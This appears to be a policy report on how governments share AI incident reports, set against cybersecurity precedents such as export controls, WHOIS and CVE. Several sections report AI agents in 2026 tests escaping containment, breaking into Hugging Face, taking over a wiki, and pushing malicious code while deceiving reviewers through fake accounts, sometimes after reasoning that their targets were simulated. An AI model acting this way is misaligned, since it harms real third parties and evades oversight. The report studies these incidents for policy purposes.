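| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 protects trade secrets and security interests | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
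| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Article 78 | Yes, on the same condition |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records law | None given; the law mentions only American recipients |
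| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | None given |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No trigger for single incidents; developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to them | None for single incidents | Science ministry, which receives the results of risk management | No rule specific to incidents | No power specific to incidents |
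| Japan | No duty; the government studies harmful cases and expects companies to cooperate | None | None designated | Depends on the inquiry | No power specific to incidents |
| Britain | No AI-specific duty | None | Existing regulators, for example for medical devices or data breaches | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |

The EU imposes the strongest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible remedies, and the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

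However, the EU duty to report incidents begins only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was one it never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that EU law did cover the incident but might not cover the next one. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased model, the case for a legal duty to report would probably have been much weaker.

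OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack anyway. It also filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki. So at least two incident reports have gone from an American company to an allied regulator. But a duty to report may reveal little when companies fail to notice incidents. Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, which OpenAI's own monitoring and the AI Office had both missed.

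The EU's separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring, has barely begun. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed many of the rules for these systems. One related duty, to assess effects on fundamental rights, now starts on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). National authorities will probably receive few Article 73 reports before then.

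California's law, which took effect in January 2026, lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It doesn't list foreign governments. A report could still reach the British government through Washington, but both state and federal officials would have to choose to send it on. The law omits Kenya as well as South Korea, so industrial rivalry is unlikely to explain the omission. State legislators probably weren't thinking about allied testing institutes when they wrote it.

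If an American AI agent badly damaged a power station outside Dublin and a hospital patient died, the developer would have two days to tell Brussels. From January, it would also have 72 hours to tell New York and, if the death resulted from a loss of control over the model, 15 days to tell California. No AI law would require it to tell the British government, even though Northern Ireland shares an electricity market with the Republic of Ireland. British officials would probably hear from the grid operator or the news, and would then have to ask Brussels or the company for details.

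### The OECD's form and the G7's questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to make incident reports comparable. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that EU incident monitoring would try to match the framework "wherever possible". The guidance does not cover the Article 55 reports on general-purpose models, which allied testing institutes would most want to see.

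A report to California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. A report under the EU's code of practice also covers the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the root cause, and the steps taken in response. The OECD, EU and Californian forms all include the date and a description, and they match loosely on harm. An official in Tokyo who had all three reports could count similar incidents, but would need the European one to learn how to prevent another.

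Even the date of an incident can differ between reports. AISI says the conduct in its July incident began on 25 July, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* gives 26 July. The two systems have no shared case number, so a government that received both entries with the names removed could count one incident as two.

The framework is a reporting form and does not give governments a confidential channel for sharing incident reports. The OECD also runs an AI incidents monitor, which collects its cases from news reports. South Korean officials can use it to see what journalists reported about an incident in California, but not what a company told the Californian authorities in confidence.

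Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD also runs, companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can learn that a company has a procedure for handling incidents, but not what happened when the company used it.

None of these international systems transmits non-public incident reports between governments. If governments agreed to such an exchange, the OECD's standard form would make it easier because they would not first have to negotiate which fields a report should include.

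### AISI's incident in July 2026

Information about AISI's own incident moved without a legal duty to share it. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived the people reviewing it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

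AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, says that the institute had by then told GitHub, the American platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to notify affected users. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI models.

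The announcement does not give the date when AISI first contacted Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models were involved. It also does not mention AISI telling CAISI, the EU's AI Office or the rest of the Network. They could all read about the incident a week after AISI discovered it, and some may have heard privately before that.

Probably no AI law required anyone to report the incident. Britain has no such duty. The EU defines a reportable incident by the harm it causes, and AISI found none. California's law covers a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, but this agent deceived outsiders. AISI published the report voluntarily, although it exposed weaknesses in AISI's own work. AISI had left internet access open, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had set some tasks that could not be solved in the intended way.

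The decision also put AISI's relations with American developers at some risk. Rivalry would not have discouraged publication much, since it embarrassed American developers rather than British ones. A better test of rivalry's effect would be a similar failure in a British company's model.

#### The two accounts

In a cautious first public response, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with AISI "to learn more about this incident", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both organisations published detailed analyses on 23 October, and AISI (2026) described Anthropic's as independent of its own.

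The AISI and Anthropic figures are consistent but cover different sets of runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models, or about 8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5, or about 21 per cent. The tenth run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that received only the overall rate would seriously underestimate how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions.

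Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better when the two organisations tested them for similar conduct. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reason for the improvement matters to any government deciding whether to trust the next model.

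AISI's researchers were cautious because of the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes nothing is real.

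XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the conduct about as serious as that in another Mythos 5 incident, which the company had disclosed in July and analysed in detail in September. Because both analyses are public, an institute in Seoul or Ottawa can compare them and judge the disagreement. A confidential summary agreed between AISI and Anthropic might well have left out the disagreement.

### Incident information during the autumn dispute

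Anthropic's response to the July incidents suggests another reason AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the day before the launch, that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It had since resumed them, and now asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check that tasks were solvable, and monitor every run. Jones (2026) described the launch in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* as the first time the company had bypassed AISI.

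If the pause covered most of August, AISI may have lost the weeks in which it would have tested the model. It was also one of the organisations whose test had gone wrong. But the pause covered only cyber tests, and comparable American organisations reportedly did get access. They may have met the new conditions sooner, or Anthropic may have treated them differently because they were American. The pause makes the launch weaker evidence of protectionism than it seemed in September, but doesn't rule protectionism out.

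AISI had no chance to test Anthropic's new model before launch, which made it harder to check the company's claims about it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent for the earlier model. AISI's later doubt about whether models recognise tests also applies to this kind of improvement.

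Anthropic and AISI kept sharing information about the July incident during the dispute. They published their analyses a month after the White House's request to developers and less than two weeks after its reported reversal. This fits the argument in *The Singapore Consensus* that competitors can share lessons from failures even while keeping their latest capabilities secret.

However, the evidence for that argument is modest. Anthropic had little left to keep secret, since the incident had been public since August. AISI had also run the test itself, using access to Mythos 5 that Anthropic had given it earlier, so it did not need a report from the White House or Anthropic. If a government loses access to new models, it will stop discovering incidents of this kind, and a count of incident reports might not show the loss until much later.

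OpenAI's cooperation led to another exchange. Before GPT-6 Astra's September release, AISI tested it for the conduct seen in July, this time entirely in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out more unsanctioned attacks than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI published this finding on 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House request.

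AISI designed the test with recent incidents in mind, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed on their own websites. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, and it found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic didn't know about that incident for about seven months, so no government could have shared it during that time.

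Companies' public posts have done more to spread incident information than any official channel on record. They reach both allies and competitors without depending on confidentiality arrangements. But each company chooses what to include, and what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office.

### OpenAI, its researchers and METR

Sharing safety information can also be difficult within one country. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the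 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what the researchers sent to METR or which rule it broke. A company can have good reasons to control such messages, since a careless one could reveal an unpatched flaw or a customer's data. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

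Under either account, the dispute over sensitive information was between two American organizations, METR and OpenAI, and involved no foreign government, so neither export controls nor rivalry between allies can explain it. If employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator in their own country, they will probably be at least as careful with a testing institute abroad. An allied government could then receive an incomplete account and wrongly blame the US government for the gaps.

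Anthropic dealt with the same problem by contract. According to Anthropic, its agreement with METR on the incidents Anthropic found in its own tests gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. An employee answering METR's questions under those terms has clearer protection than one who must interpret a general policy on sensitive information. Governments could ask for a similar clause in their testing agreements with developers.

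METR may also become an informal link between countries. It has investigated the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and expects to review AISI's. If both reviews go ahead, a private American organisation will be able to compare failures that three separate bodies recorded. No allied government is known to have made such a comparison using confidential files.

### Rivalry, new rules and company secrecy

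When governments don't share AI incident reports with each other, it is mostly because their rules are new and poorly matched. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, New York's law has not taken effect, and South Korea's science ministry promised companies at least a year without fines. The EU also needs a confidentiality arrangement with each foreign regulator before it can pass reports on.

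Company secrecy probably explains more of the gaps in the reports themselves. Developers decide how closely to search their records, and they usually write the first account of what went wrong. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their practices. The Commission would not need to ask how many incidents occurred if it already had full reports.

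The evidence that rivalry keeps incident reports from crossing borders is much weaker. No government is publicly known to have given an incident report to one ally and refused it to another with a competing industry. Rivalry could still have made governments slower to adopt reporting rules, since a government that wants to attract AI companies may hesitate to impose duties on them. Britain and Japan both want to attract these companies and neither requires them to report incidents, but both also generally prefer light regulation, which could also explain the lack of a requirement.

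The European Commission may soon have the first confidential file that many allies want. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations in December. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. British, Japanese and Korean officials would have reason to ask what the companies told her staff. The Commission's answers to each of them would be better evidence of how rivalry affects sharing than anything in the 2026 record of incident reports.

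## Evidence from cybersecurity

Allied governments exchanged warnings about software flaws long before they began testing AI models. Their rules have changed several times since 2013, so we can compare what people who find and fix flaws could learn before and after each change.

| Policy change | Before | After | Best available measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on intrusion software, agreed in 2013 | HP sponsored a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2014 | HP withdrew in 2015; the contest had a new corporate sponsor by October 2016 | One contest; nobody counted reports across borders |
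| EU privacy law, in force from May 2018 | Domain owners' contact details were usually public | Sellers hid the details for most domains | A count of records and two surveys of investigators |
| Threatened end of US funding for the CVE catalogue, April 2025 | One shared catalogue that depended on American money | The same catalogue, with European alternatives beside it | No interruption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting from September 2026 | No EU-wide duty on product makers to report exploited flaws | A first warning within 24 hours | Too early for one |

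### Export controls and a contest in Tokyo

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control intrusion software, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. According to *Licensed to Pwn*, a conference abstract, the agreement covered 41 countries and a range of security products that those countries had not previously controlled. The controls could also affect security researchers, because a researcher reporting a flaw may send the same technical details abroad as a company selling spyware. The arrangement is non-binding, so each country writes its own version of the rules. The Register (2015) reported in February that researchers were worried they might break the law by attending Pwn2Own, a hacking contest.

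At Pwn2Own, researchers break into phones and computers for prize money, and the organisers pass the flaws to the manufacturers. HP's Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws to get them fixed, sponsored the mobile version in Tokyo in November 2014. On the first day, contestants broke into every device they attacked, according to eWeek's *Mobile Pwn2Own Hackers Exploit NFC, Browsers and More* (2014).

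HP withdrew from the next Tokyo contest. Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the problem was speed, because a finding passes from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer in real time. If a Korean researcher demonstrated a flaw to HP's staff in Tokyo and they sent it to Apple in California, each step might need a licence, which no licensing office could issue that quickly. HP blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" and had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

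Threatpost notes that HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring, although Canada is a Wassenaar member too. This suggests that Japan's version of the rules mattered more than the international agreement. The comparison is imperfect because HP's lawyers had several more months to find problems before Tokyo.

Dragos Ruiu, who organised the Tokyo event, called HP's withdrawal the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (Ruiu, 2015), he promised to hold the contest anyway and asked others to fund the prizes. It went ahead on a smaller scale, so fewer reports came through it, but at least one flaw, in the Chrome browser on Android, was still reported to Google.

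In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The exemption closely fits HP's problem, since the Zero Day Initiative existed to get flaws to the people who could repair them. But the contest had already returned to Tokyo in October 2016, more than a year before the exemption, with $215,000 in prizes, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). By then Trend Micro, a Tokyo-based security company, had bought the Zero Day Initiative from HP. The change of owner could explain the contest's return better than the exemption does, since Trend Micro may have had different lawyers or more experience with Japanese export law.

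The United States offers no clean test either, because American researchers never worked at home under controls that lacked the exemption. The Commerce Department proposed a version of the controls in May 2015, and one of its officials said that year that no other rule from his office had drawn as much attention. After security companies and researchers objected, the department held off and adopted the controls only in 2021, with the exemption.

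The repair probably removed a real legal risk, but nobody has published a count of cross-border vulnerability reports that would show how much difference it made. Countries also took four years to agree on it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that export-control groups of this kind are too slow for advanced AI because they decide by consensus among many members.

Industrial rivalry had very little to do with this. Japan had no evident wish to keep phone flaws from American manufacturers, and the contest mostly helped those manufacturers. Governments trying to restrain spyware dealers wrote a rule broad enough to frighten a legitimate company. An AI laboratory's lawyers could react the same way to an unclear rule about foreign testers. An ally that received less information as a result might wrongly suspect protectionism.

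### The loss of domain-owner records

Until 2018, anyone could usually use a public system called WHOIS to look up who had registered an internet domain. An investigator who found a fake banking site could search for other domains registered with the same email address and warn people before the criminals used those domains. Even false registration details helped, because criminals often reused them.

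The EU's GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted a Temporary Specification that let domain sellers hide most details about domain owners. Investigators could still see technical data, such as the date of registration, but had to request the rest case by case. ICANN (2021) defended the change as a way to comply with the GDPR while keeping as much of the old system as possible, with most personal data available through tiered access.

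By January 2021, the records for only 13.5 per cent of domains identified an owner, according to Interisle Consulting Group figures published by CircleID (2021). Domain companies had hidden the contact details for 57.3 per cent of domains. Interisle estimated that only about 11.5 per cent belonged to individuals whom the GDPR might protect, so the companies hid roughly five times as many as the law seemed to require. Most of the remaining anonymous domains presumably used privacy or proxy services, which owners could buy before the GDPR. The law caused a large part of the loss of ownership data, but cautious companies and these older services also caused much of it.

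#### What investigators reported

Two industry groups surveyed investigators about the effects: the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and M3AAWG, whose members work against spam, malware and other online abuse. The first survey, reported in *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018), drew 327 responses about four months after the change. The share of respondents making between one and 100 searches a day had dropped from 51 to 34 per cent, and the share making more than 100 had dropped from 26 to 15 per cent. Forty-nine per cent said that hidden data had led them to use WHOIS less, and another 13 per cent had stopped using it.

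Investigators also described taking days to deal with attacks that they had previously handled in hours or a day. One respondent had abandoned academic research that used owners' details to find lookalike domains and warn potential victims of email fraud. Some network operators responded to the lack of data by blocking entire top-level domains (web address endings such as .com), which also blocks legitimate sites.

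The second survey, *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS* (Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson, 2021), had 277 responses. Two-thirds of respondents said they had become less able to detect malicious domains, and 94 per cent said hidden data hampered their work linking domains to attackers. More than 70 per cent said it now took unacceptably long to respond to threats. When dealing with malware and similar attacks, about 65 per cent needed data requests answered within a day, but ICANN's planned system allowed up to ten business days. However, the effect on the number of searches was weaker than in 2018.

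These percentages are less precise than they look. The groups recruited respondents through mailing lists that reached an estimated 2,500 to 5,000 people in 2018, so perhaps 7 to 13 per cent answered. Piscitello gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample, and people angry about losing WHOIS had more reason to reply. Respondents also estimated their earlier use from memory in 2018, and nobody checked these "before" figures against search logs.

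The respondents also changed between the surveys. In 2021, 40 per cent were security professionals and 25 per cent were legal or intellectual-property specialists, a noticeably larger legal share than in 2018. Lawyers who pursue counterfeiters have a commercial interest in seeing domain owners' names. Piscitello worked for Interisle and helped to lead both surveys, so the count of records and the survey results are not fully independent. APWG had also proposed its own alternative in a submission to ICANN in June 2018, before it surveyed investigators.

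It is reasonable to believe the investigators who said in surveys that their work became slower, but none of these figures shows how many more people criminals defrauded as a result. The security company Recorded Future found no rise in spam during the first 90 days, but that is a short period and spam is only one kind of abuse.

An EU law reduced what investigators in allied countries could see. European police lost access to the same public records as American security companies, which is evidence against rivalry as the cause.

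#### Data localisation and security

The GDPR did not require anyone to keep domain records in Europe. In a paper first released in 2022, Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, American scholars of privacy law, studied a stricter rule, a ban on sending data abroad. They compared the ban with ISO 27002, an international list of security practices, and concluded that it would interfere with 13 of the list's 14 groups of controls. For example, if a company's offices in Paris and Tokyo could not send their login records to a central security team, the company could struggle to notice that the same attacker had tried stolen passwords in both cities.

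They also examined the effects on outside security companies and on unpaid exchanges of threat information between organisations. In a later paper, written with staff of the security company CrowdStrike, they went through attackers' known techniques to see where localisation would leave defenders with less information. CrowdStrike has a financial interest in the answer because it sells security services that depend on combining data from many countries.

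The mechanism is convincing, but the argument in these papers is based on what defenders do, without a comparison of attacks before and after a localisation law. The papers show how localisation could reduce sharing but do not measure how much it has. For AI, the closest parallel is the record of an agent attacking organisations in several countries. Localisation would affect a table of test scores much less.

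### A shared catalogue with one paymaster

Security staff identify most publicly known software flaws by a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The Heartbleed flaw, for instance, is CVE-2014-0160. A hospital in Lyon and a manufacturer in California can use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

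On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the board of the CVE programme, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. The catalogue kept running with no measured loss of information, but security agencies across the world discovered that a tool they used every day depended on one American contract.

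The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US agency NIST, adds details to CVE entries, such as a flaw's severity and the products it affects. In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this work, partly because of limited resources. The security company VulnCheck found that NIST had left unanalysed more than nine-tenths of the flaws it received over the next three months. American companies lost these details at the same time as foreign ones, so rivalry is an implausible explanation.

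European alternatives grew after the CVE scare, but the scare did not prompt all of them. In May 2025 ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database, which a 2022 EU cybersecurity law had already required. Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre started a more decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities in April 2025. Japan has had its own public database for much longer, run partly by the agency that now houses the country's AI Safety Institute.

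Having more databases protects allies if the American system fails, but the same flaw could end up with several numbers. Europe has reduced that risk by also staying in the American-funded system. ENISA's entries include CVE numbers, and in November 2025 the agency took on a larger role in the CVE programme, supervising some of the organisations that assign them. The programme continued after the extension ended in March 2026 and remains the common reference. It still relies on American money, but Europe could now record new flaws elsewhere if it were interrupted.

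Allies have been able to build a backup for the CVE list of software vulnerabilities because its entries are public and anyone can copy them. A European testing institute that loses access to an unreleased American model has no equivalent backup, because it cannot copy the model in the same way.

### Europe's new reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates a regional route for some of the most sensitive vulnerability reports. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Each report goes at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national cybersecurity response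 team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold.

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in an American company's router. The company must warn the European authorities within a day, perhaps before it has a patch. The Act does not require anyone to forward that warning to Britain, Japan or the United States. The authorities can still alert those countries through existing contacts, and the company has a commercial reason to warn customers everywhere.

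More than 50 security experts objected to a draft of the law in October 2023. They feared that dozens of government bodies would end up with a near real-time list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence agencies could use. A hurried report might also distract the engineers trying to fix the flaw. The experts had in mind the example of China, which has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours since 2021. Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses those reports.

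The final Act partly addresses these objections. It lets a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons and, in exceptional cases, withhold the technical details even from ENISA. The delay reduces the number of people who could leak a flaw, but it also leaves other European teams less able to defend against it.

Less than three months of reporting is too little to show whether these fears were justified. Useful measures would be how many reports were filed, how long they took to reach other national teams, and how many flaws attackers exploited more widely after a report. But an attack after a report would not prove a leak, because the Act covers only flaws that someone was already exploiting.

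Manufacturers worry that any government, including an allied one, might keep a security flaw secret and use it for spying. This worry has little to do with which government's companies win market share. It is also relevant to AI testing, since an institute that asks a developer for a working jailbreak has to persuade the developer that the jailbreak will not reach the government's own hackers.

### Gold Eagle and flaws found by AI

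AI models are finding software flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for these flaws, on 14 July 2026, under the president's June executive order. According to the law firm Steptoe, it is meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and organise repairs. The Treasury Department houses it, the Pentagon and CISA support it, and open-source software providers take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

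The Gold Eagle clearing house adds to existing ways of reporting flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as one of several new options for companies. CISA keeps its older reporting system, VINCE, for traditional reports and sends AI-assisted ones to Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, but that it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

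#### Who receives the findings

In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promises to send useful information to defenders "across the Federal government and the private sector". The announcement names American agencies, American infrastructure companies and open-source partners, but no allied government. In it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross talks about "cementing American AI dominance". Allies may still receive information, since security agencies often exchange warnings under arrangements they do not advertise.

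It is also unclear when a manufacturer will be told about a flaw in its product. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, notes that neither the executive order nor CISA's August fact sheet explains who may delay a disclosure. The US government already has a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use. Schlangen wants Congress to require immediate notice to the manufacturer by default, and to make any agency that wants a delay go through that process.

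Such a delay would leave American companies as exposed as their competitors in allied countries, so secrecy for security reasons would explain it better than rivalry. An ally could even cause the delay. According to the process's published charter, agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the United States discloses. If Britain reported a flaw in confidence, the United States might therefore keep it secret from Germany at Britain's request.

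Allies will eventually get the patch for most flaws, because Microsoft and other large suppliers sell the same software in many countries, but they may not get a temporary defence before the patch arrives. Suppose that Gold Eagle confirms a flaw on 1 October and the supplier releases a patch on 21 October. If Gold Eagle gives an American power company a temporary defence on 3 October and tells a German one nothing, the German company is exposed for another 18 days. A count of published patches would show both countries receiving the same information. No public record gives these dates for Gold Eagle's cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening.

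Allies still receive information about methods. Around the time Gold Eagle launched, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance with CISA, Japan's computer emergency response centre and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre on how organisations should work with outside researchers who find flaws. This resembles the joint tests of AI models, in which governments shared techniques much more readily than damaging results.

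#### Who gets the tools

Gold Eagle may matter more to allies because it reportedly controls who can use the best models to find flaws. CNBC reported in July that Anthropic would need government approval to add partners to Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI would need the same for its similar programme, Daybreak. The Next Web quotes a White House official denying that the government provides "approvals for AI releases", while Quartz (2026) describes a central body with authority over which partners join new launches. Both articles draw on the CNBC report, and Gold Eagle's link to the approvals appears to rest on one unnamed person.

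The outlook for foreign defenders was better before the launch. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported at the start of July that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, which Anthropic had planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A bank in Milan with access to the model, for example, could examine its own software without waiting for information from Gold Eagle. If Washington approved only American partners, the bank would depend on others to find flaws in its software and report them.

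If officials admitted an American bank to one of the programmes and refused an equally secure Italian competitor, that would be a better sign of rivalry than silence about a particular flaw. There is no public list of applications and refusals, so nobody outside the programmes can make that comparison.

According to the German Marshall Fund article, trust between American and European cyber specialists remained strong after the June ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models because of years of joint work. The article cites an open letter in which more than 100 American and allied experts asked Washington to lift the ban. The letter shows that specialists wanted cooperation, but it does not measure what their governments exchanged.

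### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

An announcement on 2 December gives better evidence of what governments exchange. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". At the same time, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It withheld the details of the discoveries.

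Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the day after the public statement that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid, but declined to name the affected algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC also published advice that referred to "today's advisory" from the Americans, which suggests that it knew about the advisory in advance.

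Britain therefore still received urgent warnings about AI discoveries from the United States, less than two months after the dispute over AISI's access to new models. Whitehouse did not disclose when the warning arrived or how much technical detail it contained. If the NSA had told the British only that some algorithm was weaker than expected, they could have repeated the warning but not checked it. Whitehouse was confident that the discovery was valid, so they may have received more detail than that.

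The evidence for other allies is thinner. On 3 December, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommended switching quickly to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reports that the European Commission shared the American concerns and that German authorities might shorten their deadlines. The Commission and the German authorities could have been reacting to the public warning alone. No public information shows whether Japan or South Korea received the details.

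If the United States did tell Britain more than it told Germany, its close intelligence ties with Britain would explain the difference better than rivalry would, as they did for the early joint tests by the United States and Britain.

The secrecy also caused problems within the United States. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, and the vague warnings left many people unsure what had happened. American businesses knew as little as foreign ones, which again suggests that security concerns explain the secrecy better than industrial rivalry does.

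On 30 November, in the same week, Anthropic published research on a possible quantum attack against lattice cryptography, a basis for newer encryption standards. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Whitehouse confirmed that this research was separate from the secret discovery. Anthropic's research had no practical consequences for present-day systems, while the secret discovery concerned algorithms already in use, so disclosing it would probably have been more dangerous. This is consistent with security, rather than commercial advantage, deciding what became public.

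### Software flaws and AI evaluations

These cases are most useful as a guide to vulnerability reports about AI systems. If a flaw lets an attacker take over the computer an AI agent is using, the developer can fix it much as it would fix a flaw in a browser. Once customers have installed the patch, the old details are of little use to an attacker, so the developer gains little by keeping them secret. Its foreign customers also benefit, which gives both the company and its government a reason to share.

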